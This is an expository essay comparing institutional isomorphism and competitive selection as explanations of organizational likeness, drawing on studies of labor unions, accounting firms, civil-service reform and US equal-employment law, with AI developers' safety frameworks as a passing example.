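# Institutional isomorphism and competitive selection as explanations of why organizations become alike

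## The question and the two answers

Organizations that do the same kind of work often come to resemble each other. Hospitals have much the same departments everywhere, and big accounting firms have much the same ranks from junior to partner. Sociologists have two main explanations. According to the theory of institutional isomorphism, organizations change to match their surroundings because they obey the same laws, copy the same models and hire people with the same training. According to the theory of competitive selection, organizations mostly change little, but those poorly suited to their surroundings fail and better-suited ones take their place.

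AI developers are a recent example. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. One company may have written a framework and the others followed, perhaps because they admired it or because governments pressed them to. But an industry can also become more alike without any firm changing, if the firms that differ go out of business.

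Suppose that three of ten developers have a safety framework, and that five years later every developer still in business has one. The other seven may have written their own frameworks, or they may have gone bankrupt because large customers would not buy from a developer without one. Either way, the share of developers with a framework rises from 30% to 100%, and someone who surveys the industry only at the end will see no difference. Telling the two histories apart requires finding out what happened to the other seven.

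### Forms, populations and fields

A count like this needs a rule for which organizations to include. An organizational form is the set of core features (goals, authority structure, technology, market) that makes organizations the same kind. Michael Hannan and John Freeman, the sociologists whose 1977 article founded organizational ecology, compared a form to a blueprint. They thought a researcher could infer the blueprint from an organization's written rules, from who actually does what, or from what insiders and outsiders consider the proper way to organize.

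A population is all the organizations of one form that depend on the same resources. In the passage that Managing Research Library's *populations of organizations* reproduces, Hannan and Freeman first set a boundary, which may be a territory or a market, and then include every organization of that form inside it. They acknowledge that such populations are abstractions that researchers define for a purpose. The members of a population belong together because a change in the environment affects them in roughly the same way.

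The institutional explanation looks at organizational fields, which are wider than populations. Its standard statement, DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), defines a field as all the organizations that together make up a recognized area of activity, including suppliers, customers and regulators as well as rivals. The firms that train large general-purpose AI models would form a population. Their field would also include the chipmakers, the cloud companies, the businesses that buy access to the models and the government bodies that test them. The wider unit is useful because a regulator can change every AI developer, even though it does not compete with them and cannot lose customers to them.

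Isomorphism means "same shape". In this literature it refers both to the process by which organizations in the same environment come to resemble one another and to the resulting likeness. Legitimacy is acceptance of an organization or practice as proper, lawful or simply taken for granted. It matters because it brings money, customers and staff. In the 1977 paper that began the modern institutional approach, Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations that adopt prevailing practices improve their chances of survival whether or not the practices make them more efficient. It is therefore hard to infer efficiency from survival, since a practice can be common among survivors because it works or because outsiders would not deal with organizations that lacked it.

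### From Weber to the two founding questions

The observation that modern organizations converge is much older than either theory. In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber saw bureaucracy, with its written rules, specialized tasks and chains of command, spreading into every sphere of life. Powell (2023), looking back on the 1983 paper in the lecture *The Iron Cage Revisited*, says that Weber saw the market economy and the modern state as the main drivers. The market argument is that a firm with calculable, predictable procedures will tend to beat one that runs on custom and favour. The "iron cage" of the title is the usual English phrase for Weber's image of the resulting order.

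The American sociologist Amos Hawley stated the more general principle that units facing the same environmental conditions come to take the same form. He worked in human ecology, the study of how human communities sustain themselves in their environment. His principle does not specify how units come to take the same form, and the later theories differ on this point.

Hannan and Freeman began by asking why there are so many kinds of organization. They answered that environments vary and that competition determines which forms survive in each. Most writers on organizations at the time held what Hannan and Freeman called the adaptation view, in which managers scan the environment for threats and opportunities, choose a strategy and adjust the structure to suit. Hannan and Freeman thought this view overrated how easily organizations change, since so much in and around them resists it. If existing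 organizations are slow to alter their core features, the mix of forms has to shift mainly because some organizations die and others start up.

Hannan and Freeman accepted that organizations learn and that leaders make plans. They wrote that a complete theory would include adaptation as well as selection, but they wanted to see how much selection could explain by itself. DiMaggio and Powell remarked that Hannan and Freeman allowed for two routes to likeness, one in which badly suited forms drop out and one in which decision-makers learn the appropriate response, but studied almost only the first. Whether a change counts as selection or adaptation also depends on the unit being studied. When ill-suited firms close, the industry as a whole has "adapted" even if no firm in it has. Hannan and Freeman argued that the confusion goes away once the researcher chooses a unit and sticks to it.

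Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell came to the question through industries they had seen become more alike. DiMaggio had written his dissertation on cultural organizations in nineteenth-century New England, and Powell his on American book publishing, which was passing from family firms to corporations. They met at Yale in 1979. The *American Journal of Sociology*, which had published Hannan and Freeman, rejected their paper outright, and the *American Sociological Review* accepted it.

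DiMaggio and Powell inverted the ecologists' question and asked what makes organizations so similar. They argued that, since Weber's day, the state and the professions had replaced the competitive marketplace as the driver of bureaucratization. They also described a paradox. Fields often start out diverse, but once a field has settled, the people who run its organizations make them more alike while trying to change them, for reasons that are sensible from their position. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, reads the argument modestly, and I think correctly, as offering a different cause for likeness where it occurs, without claiming that likeness is more common than divergence.

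[Correction to the sentence on Beckert just above, which I garbled. It should read: "Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, reads it more modestly: the paper offers a different cause for likeness where likeness occurs, without any claim that likeness is more common than divergence."]

### Competitive and institutional isomorphism

DiMaggio and Powell divided isomorphism into two types. Competitive isomorphism is the similarity that market competition produces. They left its study to Hannan and Freeman, commenting that it suits fields where competition is free and open. Institutional isomorphism is the similarity that comes from organizations' dealings with the state, the professions and each other. Powell credits the sociologist Rosabeth Kanter with first using "isomorphism" in this sense in print.

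Institutional isomorphism has three mechanisms. Coercive isomorphism comes from law or from the demands of organizations that others depend on. Mimetic isomorphism comes from copying others when it is unclear what works. Normative isomorphism comes from shared professional training, networks and the movement of staff between organizations.

In his lecture, Powell summarized the argument in 75 words, and his summary is stricter than the paper as most people remember it. Where competition is fierce and selection on performance is intense, organizations in the same niche become similar for the reasons Hannan and Freeman gave. The institutional mechanisms apply only where those conditions don't hold and the field is well structured. This division is probably too neat, because competition can itself lead organizations to copy each other.

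Before 1925, for example, Dutch accounting firms were sole proprietorships or small firms in which every professional was a partner. Partners shared unlimited liability and usually had to agree unanimously on each new partner, so the firms seldom grew large. In 1925 four comparatively large firms began to employ salaried associates and watched them for years before promoting some to partner. By 1990, 301 firms had adopted this structure, and more than 80% of practising accountants worked in one. In *Mimicry and the Market*, Lee and Pennings (2002) used records of foundings, closures and growth as well as adoptions to study selection and imitation together. They proposed that the new structure's success in the market made it look legitimate, which led other firms to imitate it, especially firms with ties to adopters or with many adopters of similar size or nearby. Their results supported this.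 The firms were under no legal pressure to change, so the case does not test coercion.

Organizations can also become alike through a common cause, meaning a shared input or shock that makes them alike without copying, pressure or selection among them. Neither founding paper makes much of this possibility. Weber gave an example involving individuals: when it starts to rain, people in the street put up their umbrellas at about the same time, without imitating each other. Similarly, if several AI developers each found in their own tests that their models could help with dangerous biology, each might write a policy on biology without looking at its rivals' policies, and the timing would look just like imitation.

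### One scale of variety

Haveman and David (2008), in *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, call the contrast between the two founding questions illusory. Organizations can range from all unique to all identical, and whatever explains why an industry is near one end of that range also explains why it is not near the other. The useful question is how much variety there is and what raises or lowers it. The founding questions do sound like opposites, though, and AcaWiki's *The population ecology of organizations* describes Hannan and Freeman's emphasis on variety as completely at odds with the institutionalists' starting point.

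The ecologists' own theory supports this. Selection can reduce the number of kinds of organization in a given environment, but it needs existing variety to work on and does not create new kinds. Although Hannan and Freeman asked about diversity, their mechanism explains similarity at least as well. Powell now finds his own side's question somewhat exaggerated, too. He still admires the 1983 paper's opening hook, but if he had to review the paper today, one of his objections to that hook would be "Give us a break!"

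Ecologists and institutionalists differ mainly in how general they want their explanations to be and in how they measure legitimacy. Ecologists look for models that hold across many populations, while institutionalists want explanations that fit a particular time and place. Ecologists measure legitimacy by counting the organizations of a given form, because they assume people take common forms for granted. Institutionalists object that a count is poor evidence of what people think of the form, and prefer evidence such as laws, press coverage and ties to the state or the professions. Haveman and David consider ecology rigorous but narrow, and institutional theory so broad that it risks explaining nothing. In particular, it is unclear how far researchers could distinguish coercive, mimetic and normative pressures in data.

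The reason organizations become alike matters for predicting whether a practice will last. If customers drive out firms that lack a safety framework, frameworks should survive for as long as customers keep doing so, whatever managers think of them. If firms have frameworks because a respected rival has one, they could drop them when the rival does. If a law requires frameworks, it keeps them in place only while someone enforces it.

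Permanent employment in Japan shows how an established practice can end. Haveman and David cite research by Christina Ahmadjian and Patricia Robinson on Japanese firms that had guaranteed their workers jobs for life. Poor performance led firms to give up the guarantee and cut staff, and the more firms did so, the faster others followed. The guarantee had been protected because so many firms treated it as the normal way to employ people, and it lost that protection once enough of them stopped. The 1983 paper offers little explanation of how practices end. Another of Powell's objections to it is that a new practice may need an old one to die out first, so the theory of how practices spread needs an equally good theory of how they end.

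## Competitive selection: likeness through survival and replacement

Ecologists claim that populations of organizations change mainly through foundings and closures. Suppose, for example, that a town's grocers differ in a core feature: half serve customers across a counter, and half let customers pick goods off the shelves. Refitting a counter shop is expensive and its clerks know only the counter trade, so each shop stays much as it began. All the shops compete for the same households' limited spending on food. If self-service is cheaper to run, counter shops will close more often and most new shops will be self-service. Twenty years later, every grocer in town may be self-service without any shop having converted.

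Any of these steps can fail. If refitting were cheap, the counter shops would convert, and the explanation would be adaptation. If demand were growing fast enough, both kinds of shop could thrive. The theory also needs a reason, apart from the outcome, for saying that self-service suits the town. If "well suited" only means "survived", the theory predicts nothing. According to *Organizational Ecology* (Carroll, 1984), the best predictor of survival is the combination of a form with a condition in its environment. A form that does well in one place may do badly in another.

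In 1977 Hannan and Freeman borrowed a pair of equations from biology to show how competition can remove a form. Let X₁ and X₂ be the numbers of organizations of two forms. Each form has a natural growth rate r and a carrying capacity k, which is the number of organizations the environment could support if the other form were absent. The first form then grows at the rate

dX₁/dt = r₁X₁(k₁ − X₁ − a₁₂X₂) / k₁

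and the equation for the second form is the same with the subscripts swapped. The coefficient a₁₂ measures how much room one more organization of the second form takes from the first. If both forms live on exactly the same resources, both coefficients equal 1. Say the town could support 100 self-service shops or 90 counter shops. Once there are more than 90 shops in all, the counter shops dwindle while the self-service shops go on growing, and the town ends up with 100 self-service shops and no counter shops. A fairly small advantage is enough to eliminate the other form completely.

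The result changes if the two kinds of shop appeal to partly different customers. With both coefficients at 0.5, the town ends up with about 73 self-service shops and 53 counter shops. Selection therefore predicts likeness among organizations that share a niche, the set of resources a form depends on, but allows variety between niches. It can even favor organizations that differ from their competitors. Haveman and David describe research on Manhattan hotels in which competition was strongest between hotels of similar size, price and location. They also describe how large breweries competed for the mass market and left room at its edges for small specialists.

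### Why core features are hard to change

Ecologists use the term "structural inertia" for the tendency of an organization's core features to change more slowly than its environment. Hannan and Freeman listed four internal and four external sources of this inertia.

Organizations find it hard to change partly because they have spent money on plant, equipment and specialized staff that can't easily move to other work. Their leaders also get only part of the information they need about the organization. Reorganizing takes resources away from some departments immediately, while the benefits come later and are spread across everyone, so the losers have more reason to fight it than the winners have to push for it. Long-standing agreements about how to do things also give opponents a principle to appeal to and keep some options from ever coming up. Hannan and Freeman pointed out, for example, that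 few research universities with falling enrolment would seriously consider giving up teaching.

Legal and financial barriers outside the organization keep it from entering new markets and sometimes from leaving old ones. Information about the environment is hardest to obtain when conditions are unstable, which is when organizations need it most. An organization can also lose legitimacy by changing, as when a public university proposes to stop teaching undergraduates. Even when a firm can change, doing so may not help, because a strategy that benefits one firm may stop working once every firm adopts it. This is the problem of collective rationality.

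The argument applies mainly to core features. An airline can change its menus within a week but would take years to become a railway. A written policy such as a safety framework is easy to rewrite, so inertia keeps it in place only to the extent that a developer has built staff, budgets and lines of authority around it.

Hannan and Freeman mostly assumed inertia in their 1977 paper, but in 1984 they gave a reason why selection should favour it. Customers, investors and regulators prefer organizations that are reliable, in that they deliver the same quality each time, and accountable, in that they can explain what they did and why. Both qualities depend on stable routines. Organizations with stable routines therefore survive more often, and the same routines make them hard to change. Stanford Graduate School of Business, in an account of Hannan's thinking, describes inertia as a byproduct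 of this predictability and reports that he doubted organizations were very changeable because failure was so common.

Later papers formalized the argument. Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002), in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*, deduced that the more significant a change in an organization's structure, the more it raises the risk of death, and that the risk grows the longer the reorganization lasts. A companion paper, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III*, proves as a theorem that selection raises the typical level of inertia in a cohort of organizations over time, and that this effect is stronger when organizations are bad at foreseeing the consequences of change. These are deductions from assumptions, so they can't show how inert real organizations are.

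If organizations grow more inert with age and selection favours inertia, older organizations should fail less, but the data are mixed. Early studies of newspapers, unions and semiconductor firms found that older organizations did fail less, but they also tend to be larger, and large organizations fail less. In a study of New York credit unions that took size into account, failure rose with age. Haveman and David report that by 2008 most researchers expected this pattern. It is hard to reconcile with the 1984 argument, though it fits the simpler idea that organizations fall behind as the world changes around them.

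The theory gets more support from studies of change, which generally find that changing core features harms organizations. Among young technology firms in California, for example, those that changed their basic approach to employment failed more often. Bringing in an outside chief executive slowed growth in market value but did not affect how often firms failed. But poorly performing organizations may benefit from change, and I think this exception matters a good deal because they are the ones selection would otherwise remove.

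### How numbers affect foundings and failures

Ecologists also wanted to explain how many organizations a population can hold. Their standard model, density dependence, relates founding and failure rates to N, the number of organizations already in the population.

When few organizations share a form, each new one makes the form more familiar. Founders have less explaining to do, and more people have learned how to run such an organization by working in one, so foundings rise and failures fall. Once there are many, nearly everyone already accepts the form, and each new organization mainly takes members, money and customers from the rest, so both trends reverse.

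Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, tested the founding half of the model on American labor unions. Leaving aside some further terms, their equation for the founding rate was

λ(N) = c × N^a × e^(bN²)

where c stands for everything else that affects foundings, such as immigration or the historical period. The theory requires a to be positive, so that the rate rises at first, and b to be negative, so that it eventually falls. Ecologists commonly write the failure rate as

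μ(N) = d × e^(−gN + hN²)

with g and h positive, which makes failures fall and then rise.

In the fullest of their main models, Hannan and Freeman estimated a at 0.423 and b at −0.000021. For 100 unions, N^a comes to about 7.0 and e^(bN²) to about 0.81. Multiplying them gives 5.7, so the founding rate is 5.7 times what it would be with a single union. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

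| Number of unions | Founding rate compared with one union |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 5.7 |
| 211 | 3.8 |
| 340 | 1.0 |

The founding rate peaks at N = √(a / −2b), which is almost exactly 100. The 211 in the table is the largest number of national unions that existed at once, in 1954. Other things being equal, the founding rate at that number was about a third below its peak.

### American labor unions, 1836 to 1985

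The study covered every national union that Hannan and Freeman could trace over 150 years. They assembled usable histories of 633 unions from government reports, directories and labor histories. Of these, 479 were newly founded, and the rest came from mergers and splits. Foundings surged between 1883 and 1906 and again in the 1930s.

The number of unions levelled off about 40 years before union membership began to grow rapidly, and it stayed within a fairly narrow range from 1910 to 1985 while the economy and the law changed greatly. Density dependence would explain this, since a crowded population discourages new entrants even when more workers are available to join. The estimates held up when Hannan and Freeman added measures of wages, business failures, production and immigration. The Wagner Act of 1935, which gave union organizing strong legal protection, had no clear effect on foundings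 once they controlled for density. In other research, they found that the rate at which unions disbanded first fell and then rose as density increased, as predicted.

Craft unions organized workers by occupation, while industrial unions organized all the production workers at a site. The study found that the spread of industrial unions reduced the founding of craft unions, but craft unions had no such effect on industrial ones. Industrial unions thus held back craft unions without any union having to convert. Even so, the unions did not become alike. The number of craft unions peaked at 156 in 1953, and there were never more than 52 industrial unions. The study is much better evidence about what limits a population's size than about what makes its members similar.

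It also shows that copying can happen when organizations are founded. A union was more likely to start if several others had started the year before, up to a point. Researchers who had found the same pattern among newspapers in Argentina and Ireland suggested that founders took a burst of new papers as a sign of opportunity. So even when a population becomes more alike only through births and deaths, the founders of the new organizations can be imitating each other.

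Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, considered the evidence for density dependence in foundings strong, and many other populations have shown the same pattern. Makers of disk arrays, a kind of computer storage, were an exception. Growth in their numbers did not help establish this type of organization, apparently because most of the firms came from other industries and kept their old identities.

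### Firms that change, never close or get bought

Some large firms do change their core. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012 after digital cameras destroyed the market for photographic film, but Fujifilm, which had moved into medical equipment and materials for flat screens, survived. Ecologists can fairly reply that their theory is about probabilities, and that large firms disappear more often than people think. The American car industry had over 200 firms in 1910, before three came to dominate it. Carroll also cites a finding that only 53.6% of the firms in the 1955 Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, still existed in the same form in 1975.

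The Fortune figure is weaker evidence for selection than it looks, because a firm could fall outside the 53.6% by closing, merging, shrinking or turning into something else. Carroll counts radical transformation as a kind of organizational death, along with dissolution and merger. By that definition, the old Fujifilm died and a new one took its place. But if every firm that changes its core counts as dead, then it is true by definition that populations change through deaths and replacements. A fair test has to count transformations separately. Hannan and Freeman themselves proposed in 1977 to start with settings where inertia was strong enough to make a change of form unlikely.

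Other organizations hardly ever close. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that society does not let schools and garbage collectors go out of business. Carroll answered that it does let colleges, at least, go out of business. Of 516 colleges founded in 16 American states, 412 had closed by 1927. Perrow's objection still holds for some populations, such as central banks. They almost never close, yet dozens have adopted inflation targets since New Zealand's did in 1990. Selection among banks can't explain this change, because existing banks made it.

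Selection can occur even when no organizations die. If a population has ten organizations of each of two forms, and people then found 80 more of the first form, that form's share rises from 50% to 90%. Existing organizations can also grow at different rates, until one form serves most of the market. Conversely, a high failure rate does not shrink a form if people keep founding replacements. In 1983 California had about 1,600 private colleges and training schools, and roughly one opened and one closed every day.

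Acquisitions are harder to classify. In the union study, 203 unions disbanded, while 270 merged or were absorbed. Counting both as exits helps explain the number of unions but reveals little about what became of their features. A buyer may impose its own structure on the firm it buys, leave it alone as a separate division or adopt its methods. Of the thousands of American firms in business during the Revolution, 13 still existed in 1977 as independent firms and seven more as recognizable divisions of other firms. Some takeovers also reward success. When a start-up's owners sell at a high price, it leaves the population of independent firms, but it would be odd to say that its form had failed. Whether a takeover supports the selection account depends on why the buyer wanted the firm and which features remained afterwards.

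### Selection below the level of the firm

Even if firms rarely fail, selection may still act on their products and routines. The economist Paul Geroski, in *Exploring the Niche Overlaps Between Organizational Ecology and Industrial Economics*, suggests that models of selection between firms might also apply to products. A carmaker can last for a century while most of its models disappear. Routines can be selected too, as when a restaurant chain tries several kitchen layouts, keeps the fastest and uses it in every new branch.

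A scheme of variation, selection and retention helps to decide when such cases count as competitive selection. The sociologist Howard Aldrich took it from earlier work by Donald Campbell and applied it to organizations in 1979. Carroll warns that it can suggest a sequence of stages, when all three processes go on at once. For a case to count, several versions of the unit must compete for something limited, such as buyers, budget or staff time. Each version must keep its distinguishing features long enough for them to affect what happens to it, and those features must partly explain why some versions last or spread and others don't. If a firm drops a product because a supplier went bankrupt, the range of products on sale has changed, but the product's own features had nothing to do with it.

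Retention is often the hardest condition to meet. A kitchen routine may change with each new cook until little remains of what made it successful. A released version of an AI model meets the condition better than most firms do, because its trained parameters stay fixed unless the developer updates or replaces it. Suppose several developers each offer a range of models and withdraw the ones few customers use. If customers everywhere prefer the same kind of model, the remaining models will be more alike as a group, even though no developer has closed and no individual model has changed.

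When a developer withdraws a model, the developer is adapting, but the range of models on offer is undergoing selection. If a developer instead built a model like a rival's popular one, the likeness would come from copying, even if customers later decided which of the two lasted.

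## Coercive and normative pressure: likeness through law, dependence and professions

Central banks and public schools rarely close, but they change when a government, a funder or a profession expects them to. DiMaggio and Powell wrote that coercive pressure can be formal or informal, and that it can come from the law, from a more powerful organization or from the cultural expectations of the surrounding society. The term therefore covers both a court order and a grant officer's hint that an applicant ought to have a treasurer.

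Law is the most obvious source of coercive pressure. Manufacturers install pollution controls because environmental rules require them, and charities hire accountants to satisfy the tax authorities. The more a law specifies, the more alike it makes organizations. If it requires a particular filter, every factory will install that filter, but if it only caps emissions, one factory may fit a filter while another switches fuel.

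Funders and large customers can impose requirements without any law. A parent company usually makes its subsidiaries prepare accounts and budgets in its own format. A carmaker can require all its parts suppliers to hold the same quality certificate.

An organization sometimes has to look familiar to a more powerful one in order to deal with it, even if nobody demands this. The sociologist Ann Swidler studied free schools, which rejected teachers' usual authority over pupils. They still needed someone to act as "principal" because the district superintendent expected to negotiate with one. The sociologist Carl Milofsky described neighbourhood organizations that wanted to run themselves by participatory democracy but developed hierarchies to win support from donors.

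### The overlap with resource dependence

Powell also objects that coercive isomorphism, as the 1983 paper describes it, "sounds like" resource dependence, the theory Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that no organization produces everything it needs, so whoever controls a scarce and important resource has power over those who need it. An organization can comply, but it can also look for another supplier, merge with its current one, offer that supplier a board seat or lobby to change the rules.

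Resource dependence alone does not predict likeness. Suppose that ten theaters each depend heavily on a different rich patron. If one patron wants Shakespeare and another wants musicals, the theaters will become less alike. If a single foundation replaces the ten patrons and asks every theater for audited accounts and an education program, the theaters will become more alike. Each theater is no more dependent than before, but all ten now depend on the same source.

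Coercive isomorphism is also meant to cover pressure from bodies that supply nothing, such as regulators, but a regulator that can close a business controls its permission to operate, which could be called a resource. Powell's complaint therefore seems fair as far as the pressure itself goes. The two theories still differ in aim, since Pfeffer and Salancik wanted to explain how an organization copes with those who have power over it, while DiMaggio and Powell wanted to explain why a whole field becomes uniform.

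### Professions as a source of likeness

The "normative" in normative isomorphism refers to an occupation's ideas of proper practice, whether or not those ideas are good. A hospital pharmacist may insist on a second check of every dose because she learned in training that competent pharmacists do this, even if no law requires it and she isn't copying a rival hospital.

DiMaggio and Powell saw professionalization as the collective effort of an occupation's members to define their methods and working conditions, control who may join and justify their independence. Universities help by teaching the same methods to people who later work for different employers. This shared training then shapes decisions in organizations that have no contact with each other.

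Hiring also makes organizations more alike. Firms recruit from the same few schools and from each other, and they often promote their top executives from the same departments, such as finance or law. DiMaggio and Powell thought this created a pool of almost interchangeable people. Candidates also conform before anyone hires them. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, Powell recalls colorfully dressed students rushing into the bathrooms before job interviews and coming out in muted business clothes.

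Professional associations, which connect people who already have jobs, can spread change as well as defend custom. In *Theorizing Change*, Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings (2002) studied how associations helped to transform the established field of Canadian accounting firms. An association can describe what is wrong with current practice and link the problem to a solution, which Greenwood and colleagues call theorization. It can then endorse an innovation that a few members have tried locally, making it respectable for everyone else.

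Staff who change employers also carry practices with them, but it is often hard to tell which mechanism is at work. An engineer may bring a testing procedure from her old firm because she considers it proper engineering, which is normative pressure, or because the new firm hired her to obtain a successful rival's procedure, which is copying. Practices may also be alike without any norm being involved. Engineers around the world calculate the load on a bridge in much the same way, mainly because bridges everywhere obey the same physics.

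Professions can also make organizations differ. Powell now asks what happens when different groups of professionals clash. If doctors run some hospitals and accountants run others, each profession may make the hospitals it runs alike while the two groups of hospitals remain quite different. Beckert argues more generally that each of the mechanisms DiMaggio and Powell identified can support divergence as well as likeness.

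### Predictions about dependence and professionalization

DiMaggio and Powell ended their paper with twelve hypotheses, some about single organizations and some about whole fields. These are the ones that bear most directly on coercive and normative pressure:

| Level | The greater the... | The more... |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | dependence on another organization | it comes to resemble that organization |
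| Organization | centralization of its supply of resources | it comes to resemble the organizations that supply them |
| Organization | reliance on academic credentials in hiring managers and staff | it comes to resemble others in its field |
| Organization | participation of its managers in trade and professional associations | it comes to resemble others in its field |
| Field | dependence on one source of vital resources, or several similar ones | alike its organizations become |
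| Field | dealings its organizations have with state agencies | alike its organizations become |
| Field | professionalization | alike its organizations become |

According to the first two rows, an organization will resemble the one it depends on, which is not the same as resembling its peers. A firm that sells all its seats to one carmaker may well adopt the carmaker's planning calendar and quality procedures, though not its line of business. If the carmaker's other suppliers do the same, the suppliers will also become more alike. The theaters show that dependent organizations become more alike in this way only when they share a patron.

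The field-level predictions are harder to test than they appear in the table. Almost every field that deals heavily with the state, such as hospitals or banks, also employs many credentialed professionals, so comparing hospitals with restaurants, for example, would not show whether the state or the professions had made hospitals alike. A better test would compare organizations of the same kind, only some of which faced a legal requirement.

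### Civil-service reform in American cities

American cities offered such a test. In the late nineteenth century, most of them ran on patronage, in which elected politicians gave city jobs to their supporters and took them away from their opponents. Under civil-service reform, cities hired by competitive examination and could not dismiss employees for political reasons. Some states required their cities to adopt the reform, but most left the choice to each city.

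Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker used this difference in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), which followed 167 cities from 1880 to 1935. Only three states required cities to adopt civil service: New York from 1883, Massachusetts from 1884 and Ohio from 1902, at first only for police and fire departments. In those states, roughly 60% of cities adopted it within ten years. Elsewhere, it took around half a century to reach that share.

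Tolbert and Zucker then examined which characteristics predicted adoption in successive periods among the cities that were free to choose. Early on, larger cities were more likely to adopt, as were cities with a larger middle class, which the study measured by low shares of manufacturing workers and illiterate residents. In later periods, such characteristics no longer predicted adoption.

Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters had used the reform to deal with problems of their own, such as running a large and growing administration. By the later years, civil service had become part of what people expected of a properly run city, so cities adopted it whether or not they had those problems. (Late adopters may also have been imitating other cities, which is a different mechanism.)

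The result on mandates is the stronger of the two, because the gap in speed is large and has an obvious explanation. The mandates may not explain the whole gap, since states with a strong reform movement were probably more likely to pass one, and their cities may have been keener on reform anyway. The mandates also made cities less alike for a time, because cities in New York had a structure that most cities elsewhere lacked.

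The conclusion about late adopters rests on the finding that certain city characteristics did not predict adoption, which could have other causes. Once most of the large, middle-class cities had adopted, the remaining cities differed less in size and class, which made it harder to predict adoption from either. Tolbert and Zucker may also have left out characteristics that mattered.

Later research gives some support to this second possibility. Ruhil (2003), in *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, analyzed when 252 cities adopted merit systems between 1900 and 1940. He found that when and where reform happened depended largely on the characteristics of cities and their states, including the city's size and share of foreign-born residents, how it elected its officials and the length of their terms, and whether the state had a merit system for its own employees. These results cover the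 whole period, so some effects could have faded over time, but they make it less likely that cities were simply conforming.

Neither study covered the people whose jobs were at stake. For *Civil Service Adoption in America*, Anzia and Trounstine (2024) collected data on more than 1,000 municipal governments and on early firefighters' organizations. Firefighters were among the first public employees to organize, and in the first decades of the twentieth century, cities with a firefighters' organization were significantly more likely to adopt civil service. In 1932, firefighters in Salem, Oregon, dropped leaflets across the whole city in favour of a civil-service ordinance.

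Organized firefighters may have been stronger in cities that were heading for reform anyway. Anzia and Trounstine tried to address this by controlling for city demographics, comparing the same cities over time and accounting for the efforts of municipal reformers. If their finding holds, it complicates the institutional explanation. The firefighters belonged to a national association from 1918, the kind of network that normative isomorphism requires. But they also wanted secure jobs, and a city could adopt the reform because its employees had enough political power to get it, even if nobody thought it was what a proper city should do.

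### When a law leaves its meaning open

New York specified what its cities had to adopt, but many laws set out only what organizations must achieve or avoid, and professionals can then work out how to comply. American employment law is the best-studied case. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employers from discriminating by race, sex, religion or national origin, but it did not define discrimination or specify what employers had to do to show they were complying.

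Personnel managers responded after 1964 by recommending written job descriptions, formal promotion procedures, equal-opportunity offices and internal channels for complaints. Many of these practices already existed in unionized firms or in government, so the managers were largely giving them a new purpose. Their profession had already grown with the government's help, since federal intervention in the labor market during the Second World War had done much to spread formal personnel practices.

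Frank Dobbin, John Sutton and colleagues tested this account in *Equal Opportunity Law and the Construction of Internal Labor Markets* (1993). They collected the histories of 279 organizations and analyzed when each adopted formal promotion practices. Economists had attributed such practices to their efficiency, and Marxists to managers' wish to control workers. They found evidence that the practices spread after 1964 mainly because of equal-opportunity law, as personnel managers experimented with measures they hoped the courts would accept.

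Lauren Edelman (1992), in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, explained that employers and their advisers had so much room to decide what compliance meant because the law was ambiguous, regulated procedures more than results, and was weakly enforced. Employers therefore needed a visible sign of good faith. Edelman used a national survey of 346 organizations to study how they created equal-opportunity offices and anti-discrimination rules as such signs.

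In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger traced how courts began to accept grievance procedures as a sign of compliance. Personnel experts told employers that an internal complaints procedure would protect them in court, although the claim then had little legal basis. Employers adopted the procedures, and judges, who were used to hearings and appeals, came to see them as evidence of fair treatment. The procedures then gave employers much more of the protection the experts had promised.

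In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that, in some sexual harassment cases involving a supervisor, an employer could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the remedies it offered. A policy with a complaints procedure was the natural way to show such care. Some recent AI laws codify developers' existing practice more directly.

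In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and another group of colleagues examined about a thousand federal opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat an employer's policies and procedures as relevant. They also became more likely to defer to them, that is, to infer fair treatment from the existence of a procedure without asking whether it worked.

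Coercive pressure from the law thus gave employers a reason to act, and professionals, the source of normative pressure, told them what to do. Employers might have responded to the law alone in many different ways, and professionals would have had a harder time persuading them to pay for new offices without it. Personnel managers also stood to gain from a serious legal threat, which justified more staff and a bigger budget. In a study of wrongful-dismissal law, Edelman, Steven Abraham and Erlanger found that articles in professional journals greatly exaggerated the risk of losing such a lawsuit. Employers were responding partly to the law and partly to what their advisers said about it.

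Managers can also forget that a practice began as a response to law. Dobbin and Sutton argued in *The Strength of a Weak State* (1998) that managers came to justify their new personnel offices as good for efficiency and stopped mentioning the laws that had prompted them. A researcher who asked those managers why their firms had such offices would have received a sincere answer that omitted the main cause, the law.

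### Decoupling

If outsiders reward an organization for having a policy and don't check what it does, it can adopt the policy and carry on much as before, which is called decoupling. Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that decoupling follows from two problems. The structure that outsiders approve of may get in the way of the work, and different outsiders may want incompatible things. An organization can avoid both problems by keeping its formal structure separate from its staff's daily work. To keep the gap from causing trouble, managers avoid close inspection and trust that everyone is acting in good faith.

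Meyer and Rowan observed that American schools carefully controlled who counted as a qualified teacher, which grade each pupil belonged in and how many hours each subject received, but paid much less attention to what teachers did in the classroom. A school could therefore convince the state and parents that it was a proper school even though its teachers taught in very different ways.

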